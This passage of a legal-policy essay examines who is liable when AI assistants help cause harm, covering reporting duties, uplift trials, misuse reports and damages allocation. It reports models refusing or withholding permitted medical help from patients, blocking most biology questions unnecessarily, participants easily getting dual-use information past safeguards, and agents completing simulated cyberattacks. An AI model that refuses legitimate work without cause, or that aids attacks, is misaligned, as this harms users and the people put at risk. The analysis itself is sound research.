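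Europe's version of the platform model includes a duty to report. Under the Digital Services Act, a host must promptly inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. A user's messages are stored at the user's request, so the duty may well apply to an assistant's developer even if the assistant's answers fall outside the Act's protection for hosts. The Act doesn't say that a victim can sue a host for failing to report.

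Under the professional model, developers would have the clearest duty to warn third parties, but only about serious threats and usually only when the victim is identifiable. Courts would also have to decide when a conversation has become something like therapy. Discussing anger with an assistant for months resembles therapy more than asking how to modify a gun does.

If AI assistants are treated as products, bystanders can sue too, and the main question becomes whether the product was defective rather than whether the developer owed them a duty. That would help someone injured because ChatGPT lacked a reasonable safeguard. It would do less for a family whose only complaint is that OpenAI didn't call the police, because manufacturers don't ordinarily have to report their customers.

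Whether suppliers of controlled goods owe a duty to people their buyers harm depends on legislation. European chemical sellers must report suspicious buyers. American gun dealers usually don't have to, but they can be liable for negligent entrustment. A legislature could impose a similar reporting duty on AI developers. It would have to specify whether victims can sue when a developer fails to report, because breaching a duty owed only to the government might lead to a fine but no compensation for victims.

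### Whether monitoring creates a duty

The plaintiffs can argue that by looking for violent users and putting people in charge of deciding whether to call the police, OpenAI took on a duty to do that job carefully. If it had never looked, it would have had no decision to make about Van Rootselaar.

American law sometimes imposes duties on volunteers. In *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955), a tug ran aground, allegedly because a Coast Guard lighthouse had gone dark. The Coast Guard had no obligation to provide a lighthouse. But the Supreme Court held that once it did, and sailors came to rely on the light, it had to take reasonable care to keep the light working or warn them that it was out.

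Courts normally hold a careless volunteer liable only if the volunteer increased the danger or led someone to rely on the help. Neither condition seems to be met for the people of Tumbler Ridge. They presumably didn't know that OpenAI was reviewing the shooter's account, so they could not have relied on its decision, and the review didn't make her more dangerous. *Tarasoff* also weighs against them, because the court found that police officers who knew about a threat and had already acted on it owed no duty.

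The argument will be stronger in future cases. In April OpenAI said publicly that it notifies law enforcement when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" (Michigan Public (2026)). It has also promised Canada a direct contact for the country's police. If a police force or school comes to rely on those reports, a careless failure to send one would look more like the broken lighthouse.

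A duty that applied only to companies that monitor their users would give those companies a reason to stop. Prodigy faced the same problem before Section 230, when moderating its message boards exposed it to liability. Courts could avoid this by holding all developers to the standard of a reasonable developer, so that none would gain by choosing not to monitor. But that rule might require every developer to monitor private conversations, which few legislators have openly proposed.

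Monitoring also creates legal risk. Two users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy and let "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). A developer could therefore be sued for reviewing conversations as well as for failing to act on what it found in them.

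Privacy law probably doesn't prevent a report in an emergency. The federal Stored Communications Act restricts what some online services may disclose, but lets them give messages to the authorities if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. It doesn't create a duty to do so. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. So the company could probably have told the police about Van Rootselaar without breaking that law, if it had judged the danger urgent.

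The burden of a broad duty would depend heavily on false alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has 900 million users and one in a million is planning an attack. If its software detects 90 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000, it would identify 810 attackers and flag about 90,000 innocent people, or about 111 for every attacker identified. Human review could remove many of the mistakes, but sending every flagged account to the police would be reckless, and a court that recognised a duty would need to let developers make reasonable judgements. A rule limited to threats that a human reviewer considers credible would be easier to follow, but it would have left the decision about Van Rootselaar open to dispute.

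### What ruling would settle the point

Corley could end the California cases without ruling on duty if she agrees that they belong in British Columbia. If she keeps them and denies OpenAI's motion, her reasoning will influence other courts but won't bind them, and the plaintiffs will still have to prove their allegations.

State courts have the final say on American negligence law. The Ninth Circuit could ask the California Supreme Court whether a developer owes this duty, as federal appeals courts sometimes do when state law is unsettled. The answer would bind every judge applying California law. In Canada, only the Supreme Court could settle the question for the whole country.

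A useful ruling would treat the failure to call the police separately from the help that ChatGPT allegedly gave. The court could hold that a developer has no special relationship with its users and so need not report them, but still owes ordinary care to the people its model's answers put at risk. This would fit the existing cases best, because *Tarasoff* gives little support for a general duty to report, and there is a good deal of support in *Weirum* for holding a company responsible when its own words make violence more likely.

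On that approach, the families in Tumbler Ridge could sue over the advice about the ammunition device if they could prove that ChatGPT gave it and that it contributed to the deaths. The neighbour who lost his tools might also establish that the developer owed him a duty, but he would probably lose on breach, because a reasonable developer would let its assistant answer an ordinary question about padlocks.

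## How much harm refusal prevents and how much help it costs

Much of the dispute over legal duties depends on the factual question of how much an assistant's answer adds to a web search. If it adds nothing, a duty to refuse protects almost nobody, but a duty to serve everyone is dangerous if the answer adds a great deal.

Learned Hand's test for carelessness can include this point. Let u be the share of the expected harm that would not happen without the assistant. Refusal is then a reasonable precaution only if

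B < P × L × u.

In the earlier padlock example, each answer led to an average of two cents in theft losses. If nine thieves in ten would otherwise have learned the same thing from a video, u is 0.1 and each refusal prevents only a fifth of a cent of harm. If a question is about a weapon that could kill thousands, even a small u might justify refusing.

The video also lowers B, because an honest user can watch it too if the assistant refuses. Evidence that an answer would give wrongdoers little extra help is therefore a weaker argument for a duty to answer than it first appears. Refusal hurts honest people most when they have no good substitute, which is also when a wrongdoer gains most from an answer.

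### Trials in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of hands-on laboratory work, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They worked alone on tasks that together resemble producing a virus. The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

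Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further before failing. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but that interval (0.74 to 2.62) also included no effect.

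Novices seem to gain much more when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), people with little biology experience spent up to 13 hours on difficult problems. Those who could use models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with an expert comparison, they also beat experts working without AI. But the study was small, with ten participants who alternated between working with and without AI and another 47 who typically did one task each. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information, so the models' safeguards can't have been much of an obstacle.

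One explanation for the gap between the two results is that laboratory work takes manual skill, which people can't learn from a chatbot. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans attribute more of the gap to the models. They reread the participants' conversations and notebooks from the 2025 laboratory trial and found that many people had failed one task at the planning stage, where the models often gave bad advice. Only 29 of the 77 people with AI had a workable plan for that task. Of those 29, 12 (41 per cent) succeeded at the hands-on part, although the people who planned well may also have been the most able.

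Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. Their analysis makes the 2025 result much less reassuring but doesn't replace it, because nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with current models. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI has already helped non-experts do laboratory work they once couldn't have done.

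Developers have tested newer models on much smaller groups. In June 2026 Anthropic had five teams of three people plan a catastrophic biological attack on paper, using a version of Mythos 5 without its safeguards. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. In a separate trial on chemical weapons, seven chemists used the model and three had only the internet. Groups this small can't reliably measure uplift, though they can expose flaws in a plan. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons, and decided to treat the model as if it could.

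Anthropic has been more definite in public. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the model could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". A developer that has published such a statement would struggle to argue in court that its model gave no more help than a web search.

Even a large uplift in the laboratory would not increase attacks by the same factor, because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and enough luck to avoid arrest. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that if a repeat of the 2025 trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. These forecasts are informed guesses, but a legislature would need estimates of this kind.

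### Trials in computer security

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned a similar trial of hacking skills from RAND, an American research institute, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave 157 people three simulated attacks to complete. Half could use AI, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Most differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills.

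RAND's own researchers superseded this result within a month of publishing it. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run software itself, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The operators used prompts with no real security knowledge and did little except restart stalled programs.

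The study tested only the agent, with no new group of novices and no control group. Nobody defended the simulated systems, whereas a real company may notice an intruder and use AI to fix flaws in its systems. Still, the earlier finding that novices can't complete such attacks even with AI no longer holds for anyone who can install the agent, and the models of December 2026 are even stronger.

Trials will probably keep going out of date this quickly. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of security task a leading model can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months. At the faster rate, if a trial takes a year to run and publish, the models it tested will be more than two doublings behind the leading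 ones. The 2025 trials are therefore a poor basis for a statute meant to last ten years, though they remain useful evidence in a lawsuit over a conversation from 2025.

### Reports of real misuse

Trials use volunteers, so developers' reports are the main public evidence of what criminals do with assistants. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some of more than $500,000. In a Chinese state-sponsored operation later that year, the company estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded, and some of the passwords Claude reported finding didn't work. Google had reported in January 2025, before such agents were common, that government-backed hackers used its Gemini model mostly to work faster and had not gained new abilities from it.

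After a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, police said he had used ChatGPT to help plan the explosion. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful activity. If so, he misused ChatGPT, but it may not have made him any more capable of carrying out the attack.

A report of this kind can show that a criminal used an assistant, but not what he would have done without it. It leaves out misuse that nobody noticed, including misuse of open-weight models, and people who gave up after a refusal. A rise in reported cases could mean more crime or better detection. Although these reports are good evidence that misuse happens, they are little help in estimating how much of it refusal prevents.

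### What patients are told and what doctors are told

Medicine is a good field for measuring how much help caution withholds, because clinical guidelines often indicate what a good answer should contain. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) contains 60 medical scenarios, including six in which caution is the right response. Six models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick) answered each scenario ten times, for a total of 3,600 responses. All six models have since been superseded or have newer rivals. Twenty-two pairs of scenarios presented much the same problem once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's.

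In one pair, a patient has a ten-day supply of an anxiety drug that is dangerous to stop suddenly, and can't find a doctor to prescribe more in time. In all five recorded attempts, Opus refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, though it warned about stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get another prescription. When a psychiatrist asked about the same case, Opus gave a schedule all five times. The lawsuit over Bowen Wan's death gives developers some reason to be nervous about this kind of request.

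A grader scored what each answer left out, from 0 for nothing important to 4 for a complete failure to engage. Answers to patients scored 0.38 points worse than answers to doctors on average across five models. Gringras excluded GPT-5.2 from this comparison because it often returned blank answers to doctors. However, the grader, Claude Opus 4.6, was also one of the models being compared. When an independent judge, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the answers, the average gap was 0.22 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.36), and most of it came from Llama 4, which gave doctors poor answers too. The gap for Opus was 0.65 when it graded itself and 0.06 when Gemini graded it. Two other judges found average gaps of 0.16 and 0.07, with confidence intervals that included zero.

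A checklist gives slightly better evidence that models hold back particular facts. Answers to patients included 69 per cent of the checklist items likely to trigger a model's caution, while answers to doctors included 82 per cent. For other items, the figures were 71 and 73 per cent. But Opus graded these answers too, and they came from only eight pairs of scenarios.

Gringras chose situations because they had made several models cautious, so the study can't show how often ordinary medical questions get a worse answer. The patient's and doctor's versions also differed in wording and in some clinical details, so the claimed profession may not explain the whole gap. Models with more safety training did not show a larger gap, but a comparison of only five models was unlikely to detect one.

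The study also didn't follow any real patients, and a fuller answer might not have helped them. Gringras cites a randomised trial in which people who used AI did no better than a control group, although the models identified the medical condition 94.9 per cent of the time when tested alone. Similarly, the models often scored higher alone than Zhang's novices did with their help. Patients and would-be attackers may both get less from an assistant than its test scores suggest.

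### Whether withholding can create liability

Gringras argues in *Defensive AI* that limiting what an assistant says can create a new legal risk for its developer. He relies on the American rule that careless volunteers can be liable if they increase the danger. Suppose a woman describes headaches, weight loss and failing peripheral vision, and the assistant tells her only that screens often strain the eyes. She may be less likely to see a doctor than if it had refused to discuss her health.

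Gringras compares this to *Zelenko v. Gimbel Bros.* (1935), in which a department store moved a sick customer to its infirmary, where no passer-by could see that she needed an ambulance. She died six hours later. He also argues that such an assistant has a design defect because the developer already has a safer alternative in the answer the assistant gives doctors.

The theory fits false reassurance quite well. It fits the refusals in IatroBench less well, because telling a patient that stopping a drug is dangerous and that she should seek urgent care does not reassure her. *Defensive AI* also calls the withholding deterministic, which is a stronger claim than the current version of IatroBench supports. A lawyer who relied on the gap for Opus would have to explain why it nearly disappeared when a different judge scored the responses.

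Liability for helping badly also gives developers a reason not to help at all. Gringras accepts that they had no duty to answer health questions. If a court adopted his theory, a nervous developer could return to refusing all such questions, which would leave people without a doctor worse off. A professional duty of care that applied only after an assistant began giving personal advice would give developers the same reason to refuse.

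### Wrongful refusals and missed signs of distress

In RAND's security trial, half the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more further attempts. The participants were all honest people in an authorised exercise, but a real attacker might have typed the same requests. Refusals therefore obstruct both honest users and attackers, and we can't tell from these figures which group they slow down more.

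Fable 5 provides a clearer measurement. When Anthropic launched it in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. The company knew this would frustrate honest users, but thought misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for better safeguards would delay the release by weeks or months. In August it retrained its classifier, and the number of blocked biology requests fell by about 85 per cent in its tests. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests. If that is right, most of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. Users still got an answer from the weaker model, so they lost less than they would have from outright refusals.

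Too little caution can also fail users. For *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) worked with three community mental health workers to write nine conversations about everyday tasks. In each one, the user mentions five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either all in one message or gradually over 21 messages. The mental health workers decided what a good response would be, from suggesting help to pausing the task.

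Across more than 7,400 conversations, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met the standard 26 to 59 per cent of the time when the signs came together, but only 3 to 6 per cent of the time when they were spread out. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 met it 68 to 97 per cent and 59 to 87 per cent of the time. The user's messages were scripted and the standard reflects three people's judgement, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real conversations. But the drop for the first four models is too large to blame on a disputed standard, because the same standard applied to both versions.

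These results suggest that single-message tests are poor evidence of reasonable care. A developer's assistant could score very well on obvious cries for help and still miss most of the people who mention their troubles in passing. It may also miss most users who reveal a violent plan gradually, although Peart and colleagues didn't test that.

### How doctors and websites responded to liability

Nobody knows how much developers would restrict their assistants if courts held them liable for misuse, but doctors have faced a similar pressure for decades. Studdert and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties where lawsuits are common, and 93 per cent said they practised defensive medicine. Most ordered tests or referrals they thought unnecessary, and 42 per cent had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by avoiding patients with complicated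 conditions.

Those doctors were describing their own behaviour during a crisis in malpractice insurance, so they may have exaggerated. Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied actual treatment in the US military's health system, where active-duty patients treated in military hospitals could not sue but other patients could. They estimated that this immunity reduced spending on hospital care by about 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients. The survey shows that nearly all these doctors sometimes act defensively, but the military study better indicates how much this changes care.

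Neither number transfers directly to AI. A doctor usually gets paid for an extra scan, so fear of lawsuits mostly leads to more care. A developer earns very little from one more answer, so its natural defence is to refuse, much like the 42 per cent who avoided difficult patients. Doctors can also be sued for failing to treat someone, which limits how much they can avoid, whereas developers currently face little liability for refusing. The effect on assistants could easily be larger than 5 per cent.

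Websites are a closer comparison, because they lose little by removing one person's page. American copyright law protects a website from damages if it promptly takes down material after a valid complaint. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) examined a sample from more than 108 million complaints, nearly all sent to Google's search engine. About 4 per cent targeted material that plainly didn't match the copyrighted work, and another 28 per cent raised clear doubts about their validity.

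These rates cover flawed complaints, not wrongful removals, but small experiments have tested removal directly. In 2004 the Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom posted an out-of-copyright text from 1871 with ten internet providers and then sent them false complaints. Seven took it down. Dara (2011) sent flawed complaints to seven online companies in India, and six removed more than they had to. The samples are far too small to give a general rate, but they show how readily a company will remove lawful material it has no stake in.

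A developer would have much the same incentive, but it receives no complaint before it answers, so it would have to guess which requests might lead to a lawsuit. Making a classifier stricter also affects every similar question at once, while a website that gives in to a false complaint removes one page. But users know immediately when an assistant refuses and can try a rival, whereas someone searching for a deleted page may never learn that it existed.

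### Measurements that would settle the dispute

The most useful experiment would repeat the 2025 laboratory trial with current models and four groups. The first would have only the internet, the second an assistant with its ordinary safeguards, the third the same assistant without them, and the fourth a good open-weight model. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much the safeguards prevent. The fourth would show whether a determined person could get the same help elsewhere.

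The trial would have to be much larger. If 6.6 per cent of people succeed with the internet alone, researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The 2025 trial had fewer than 80. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to enlarge its human trials and to commission independent risk assessments, so that it relies less on its own evaluation of its product.

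A developer could measure wrongful refusals by having independent experts review a random sample of refused requests, with names removed, and by asking the users what they did next. It could also relax a classifier for a random half of its users first, to see how much honest work the old setting had blocked and whether misuse increased, though trying this with the most dangerous subjects would be reckless. For medical advice, researchers could change only the claimed profession in a question, have doctors grade the answers, and then follow real patients to see whether fuller answers got them treated sooner.

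Evidence about actual crimes will have to come from investigators. When an attacker used an assistant, police could record which answers he relied on and whether an ordinary search would have found the same information. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database that links AI misuse to malicious activity online. It would be most useful if it also included attacks in which an assistant refused the criminal and he went elsewhere.

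No experiment can measure the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe. For the worst weapons, a legislature will have to decide how much uplift to tolerate while that probability is still largely a guess.

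## Who pays under each model

Even good safeguards will miss some harmful requests, and somebody has to bear the loss. Suppose a man tells an AI assistant that he wants to get back at the family upstairs, then asks which household cleaners give off poisonous gas. The assistant tells him, and he releases the gas in the stairwell, permanently damaging the lungs of a woman visiting the building. Her medical bills, lost earnings and suffering come to $2,000,000, and he has only $50,000. If a court finds the developer at fault because its model answered after he had revealed his plan, it assigns 30 per cent of the responsibility to the developer and 70 per cent to him. These figures and those in the cost calculations below are invented.

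### What the stranger recovers

If the developer owes nothing, the woman gets the user's $50,000. Under several liability, each side pays only its own share, so the developer adds $600,000 and she gets $650,000. The user still owes her $1,350,000, which she will probably never collect. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full amount from either of them, so the developer must also cover what the user can't pay. It pays $1,950,000, and she recovers the full $2,000,000.

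Every model could leave her with $50,000, and every model has conditions under which she could get more.

| Model | She gets only $50,000 if | She can get $650,000 or $2,000,000 if |
|---|---|---|
| Common carrier | The developer has a carrier's protection for content | The law makes carriers answer for requests that were plainly suspicious |
| Online platform | Section 230 covers the answer | The court treats the developer as the answer's author, and she proves negligence or a defect |
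| Licensed professional | The developer owes duties only to its user | The user's threat creates a duty to protect other people |
| Product | The court sees the answer as information, or finds no defect | A missing safeguard was a defect and caused the injury |
| Controlled goods | The developer did every required check and has immunity like a gun dealer's | It skipped a required check, or ignored a warning about this user |

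She would also have to prove causation. The labels on cleaning products often warn against dangerous mixtures, so the developer could argue that the user would have made one without the AI's help. If the court agreed, she would get $50,000 under either regulatory model.

Once the developer is liable, how much she recovers, from $650,000 to $2,000,000, depends less on the model than on where she sues. In Texas, a defendant usually has to pay other people's shares only if it bears more than half of the responsibility, so she would get $650,000. California makes each defendant liable for all of the victim's financial losses, such as bills and lost earnings, but only for its own share of the suffering. If her financial losses are $1,200,000 and her suffering is valued at $800,000, she would recover between $1,440,000 and $1,490,000, depending on how the user's $50,000 is split between the two.

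Florida has mostly abolished joint liability, but it makes an exception for some cases involving deliberate crimes. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a gunman had shot a customer in a Walmart car park. The state's Supreme Court did not let the careless businesses reduce their share by blaming him. A duty to guard against crime would achieve little if businesses could always shift most of the damages to the guiltier criminal. Florida's legislature changed the rule for property owners in 2023 but not for other businesses, so an AI developer there might have to pay the full $2,000,000.

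American injury lawyers often keep about a third of what they recover, so an award of $650,000 may leave the woman with about $433,000. Few lawyers would take a difficult case for a share of $50,000. Her family, her health insurer and the taxpayer would bear much of the remaining cost.

She could recover even less if nobody had misused the assistant. If an AI agent, without being told to hurt anyone, did something that would be a crime if a person did it, a careful user would owe her nothing and she could sue only the developer. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favours strict liability, warned that in such cases "no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

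### When the user is the person hurt

Now suppose the woman is the user. She asks whether she can safely mix two cleaners, the assistant wrongly says yes, and she suffers the same $2,000,000 injury. Nobody else has done anything wrong, so joint liability is irrelevant, but the court has to decide how much of the blame is hers.

If the court again assigns 30 per cent of the fault to the developer, and 70 per cent to the victim for ignoring the label, she would get $600,000 in California, which reduces damages in proportion to the victim's fault. Texas and Florida generally give nothing to a victim who is more than half responsible. In Maryland and Virginia, any carelessness by the victim usually defeats a negligence claim. If the court decides that she acted reasonably in trusting the answer, she could recover the full $2,000,000 in all five states.

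The professional model offers a stranger relatively little, but it gives her the best claim because she relied on personal advice. Her claim is weaker under the product model, since courts have refused to treat bad information in a book or newspaper as a defective product. She could get nothing if Section 230 applied, and a carrier might limit its liability to the price of the service, as the telegraph company did with the wool dealer. A customer check would not have helped her, because knowing her name would not have corrected the answer.

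### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

The law professor Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In the stairwell case, that seems to be the user, who could have left his neighbours alone. The case of bad advice is less clear, because the developer can correct an error once for millions of people, but the woman could have read the label in a few seconds. Dividing the loss between them gives both a reason to be careful.

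Making the user pay works less well if he can't cover the damages. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. Someone with $50,000 has no more to lose in court from a $2,000,000 injury than from a $50,000 one. Prison may still deter him, but some attackers expect to be caught or to die. This strengthens the case for making the developer pay, since the developer has money and can build safeguards, but it doesn't justify charging the developer for harm that no affordable safeguard could have prevented.

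Developers can run out of money too. A company worth $10 billion can lose no more in a $100 billion catastrophe than in a $10 billion one, even if it is legally liable for the full amount. The United States dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Reactor operators now must carry insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. In return, the Act caps their total liability. Victims are assured some compensation, but they or the government bear any losses above the cap.

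### When a two-cent check is worth its cost

Learned Hand's formula can also test a safeguard that affects many users. Suppose an assistant receives 100 million requests a year, and ten of them lead to injuries of $2 million each, for a total of $20 million. A check that costs two cents a request and halves the injuries would cost $2 million a year and prevent $10 million of harm.

But the check also blocks some lawful requests by mistake. If lawful help is worth $5 a request and the check wrongly blocks 1 per cent of requests, users lose another $5 million. The total cost is $7 million, so the check is worthwhile. If it wrongly blocks 3 per cent, users lose $15 million, the total cost is $17 million, and the check does more harm than good. For each request, the check is worthwhile if

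$0.02 + ($5 × f) < $0.10,

where f is the share of requests it wrongly blocks and ten cents is the average harm it prevents. The break-even point is 1.6 per cent. So a small change in the classifier's accuracy can decide whether leaving it out was negligent.

The result also depends on how easily blocked people can get the information another way. If half of the blocked attackers found it elsewhere, the check would prevent only $5 million of harm and fail even at 1 per cent. If each wrongful block cost the user only $1 because they could easily search the web, the check would pass at 3 per cent.

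A developer deciding whether to use the check would do a different calculation. Suppose the developer earns ten cents from each request it answers, and blocked users don't leave for a competitor. At a 3 per cent error rate, the check would cost the developer only $2.3 million, because users bear nearly all of the lost value.

If the developer owes victims nothing, it has no financial reason to use even the better version of the check. If it had to pay 30 per cent of every loss, however careful it had been, the check would save it $3 million, so it would use the 3 per cent version even though everyone together would be $7 million worse off. If it also had to cover what users with $50,000 each couldn't pay, the check would save it $9.75 million. On these figures, the developer would profit from the check even if it wrongly blocked three quarters of all requests.

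This calculation quantifies Ramakrishnan's objection to general strict liability, which is that developers receive only part of the benefit of useful help. A negligence rule would avoid the problem if courts could estimate the costs correctly, because the developer would be liable for omitting the 1 per cent check but not the 3 per cent one. That would be difficult, because nobody has good public figures for wrongful refusals. Competition would also make real developers more cautious about blocking honest customers than the simple calculation suggests.

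### Terms of use and indemnities

Contracts can also change who bears the loss. OpenAI's terms for individuals, effective January 2026, limit the company's liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months. A woman paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 for her $2,000,000 injury if a court enforced the limit. Under the terms, users also agree not to treat answers as a substitute for professional advice, and most American disputes must go to private arbitration.

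A court might well refuse to enforce a limit on an AI developer's liability. British law doesn't let a business limit its liability to a consumer for death or injury caused by its negligence. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a waiver that a hospital had made a patient sign, because the hospital offered an essential public service and the patient had no real power to bargain. An AI developer could reply that nobody needs its assistant as urgently as a patient needs a hospital. The product model would have one practical advantage for users, because American manufacturers generally can't use a disclaimer to defeat an injury claim over a defective new product.

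The visitor in the stairwell never accepted the developer's terms, so those terms can't limit her claim. Contracts therefore protect developers better against claims from their own customers than against claims from strangers.

Business customers often agree to an indemnity, a promise to cover another company's losses. Suppose the assistant in the stairwell case is running inside a cleaning shop's help chat, and the court orders the developer to pay $600,000. If the shop has agreed to indemnify the developer, it must reimburse the developer. The victim still gets $650,000. If the shop has only $100,000, the developer gets that much back and bears the other $500,000.

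Under standard business terms from OpenAI and Anthropic, developers have covered certain claims that their service infringes copyright or other intellectual property. Customers have covered claims that arise from breaking the developer's rules or, in OpenAI's case, from the customer's own application. The developer's promise would not cover an injury like the one in the stairwell. The indemnity in OpenAI's terms for biology research follows the same pattern.

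The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that wants strict liability for the most powerful AI, complains that developers use such contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies. Moving the cost to the shop makes sense if the shop caused the problem, for example by telling the model to answer every question about its products. It makes much less sense if the fault lay in the model's training, which the shop can't inspect or change. Large customers can negotiate, but a small shop usually has to accept the developer's terms.

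### Insurance and its exclusions

The man in the stairwell may well have home insurance that covers accidental injuries to other people. These policies normally exclude injuries the policyholder intended, and California law forbids insurers to cover wilful acts. This is a large part of why someone who deliberately hurts a stranger can pay so little. If he had released the gas by accident, his insurer might have paid several hundred thousand dollars.

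Businesses face newer exclusions. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. If an insurer adds the broadest one to a shop's general liability policy, it can refuse to pay for injuries arising from the shop's chatbot. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an even broader exclusion for several kinds of policy, including cover for professional mistakes. A shop with one of these exclusions might have no insurance to back any promise it made to indemnify the developer.

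Some insurers, by contrast, do cover AI risks. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform badly. The Financial Times reported that October that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even the higher amount would pay for only 150 injury claims of $2 million each.

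Insurance can also improve safety if the insurer charges careless companies more. Insurers can do this for drivers because they have records of millions of crashes. They have far less evidence about which AI safeguards prevent injuries, so for now they may find it easier to exclude the risk from their policies than to price it.

### Bills that would assign liability

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told Congress in September that the principle most likely to guarantee safety was that "creators are liable for what they build and generate." But Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents exist for deciding who pays when an AI agent causes damage, and that both the developer and the user shape what a model does.

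The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would make developers strictly liable for defective AI systems, including in cases of reasonably foreseeable misuse. People could also sue over careless design, but they would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The man in the stairwell could be liable too, because the bill counts ordinary users as deployers and can hold deployers liable for intentional misuse.

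The bill is unclear about whether his victim would get $650,000 or $2,000,000. If a developer and a deployer both contributed to the harm, each could be "jointly and severally liable", which normally means liable for all of it, but only for "the portion of harm" that it caused. Another provision makes a deployer liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or outside the court's reach, but no provision makes a developer liable in place of an insolvent user. The $650,000 figure seems closer to the text, although the bill allows states to offer stronger protection. Read literally, the rule on insolvent developers could make an ordinary user pay for a bankrupt developer's mistakes, which the sponsors probably didn't intend.

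The bill is clearer about contracts. It would void terms that waive a person's rights, rule out a forum such as a court, or unreasonably limit liability for harm the bill covers. It would probably void OpenAI's $100 liability limit in a case of serious injury. A shop's promise to indemnify the developer might remain enforceable, because it changes who finally pays without reducing what the victim can claim. A shop held liable in place of an absent developer could seek its money back, but that right would be worth little if the developer was bankrupt.

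Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. PRIA's bill-tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, shows that two more senators joined as sponsors in March 2026 and lists no roll-call votes. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

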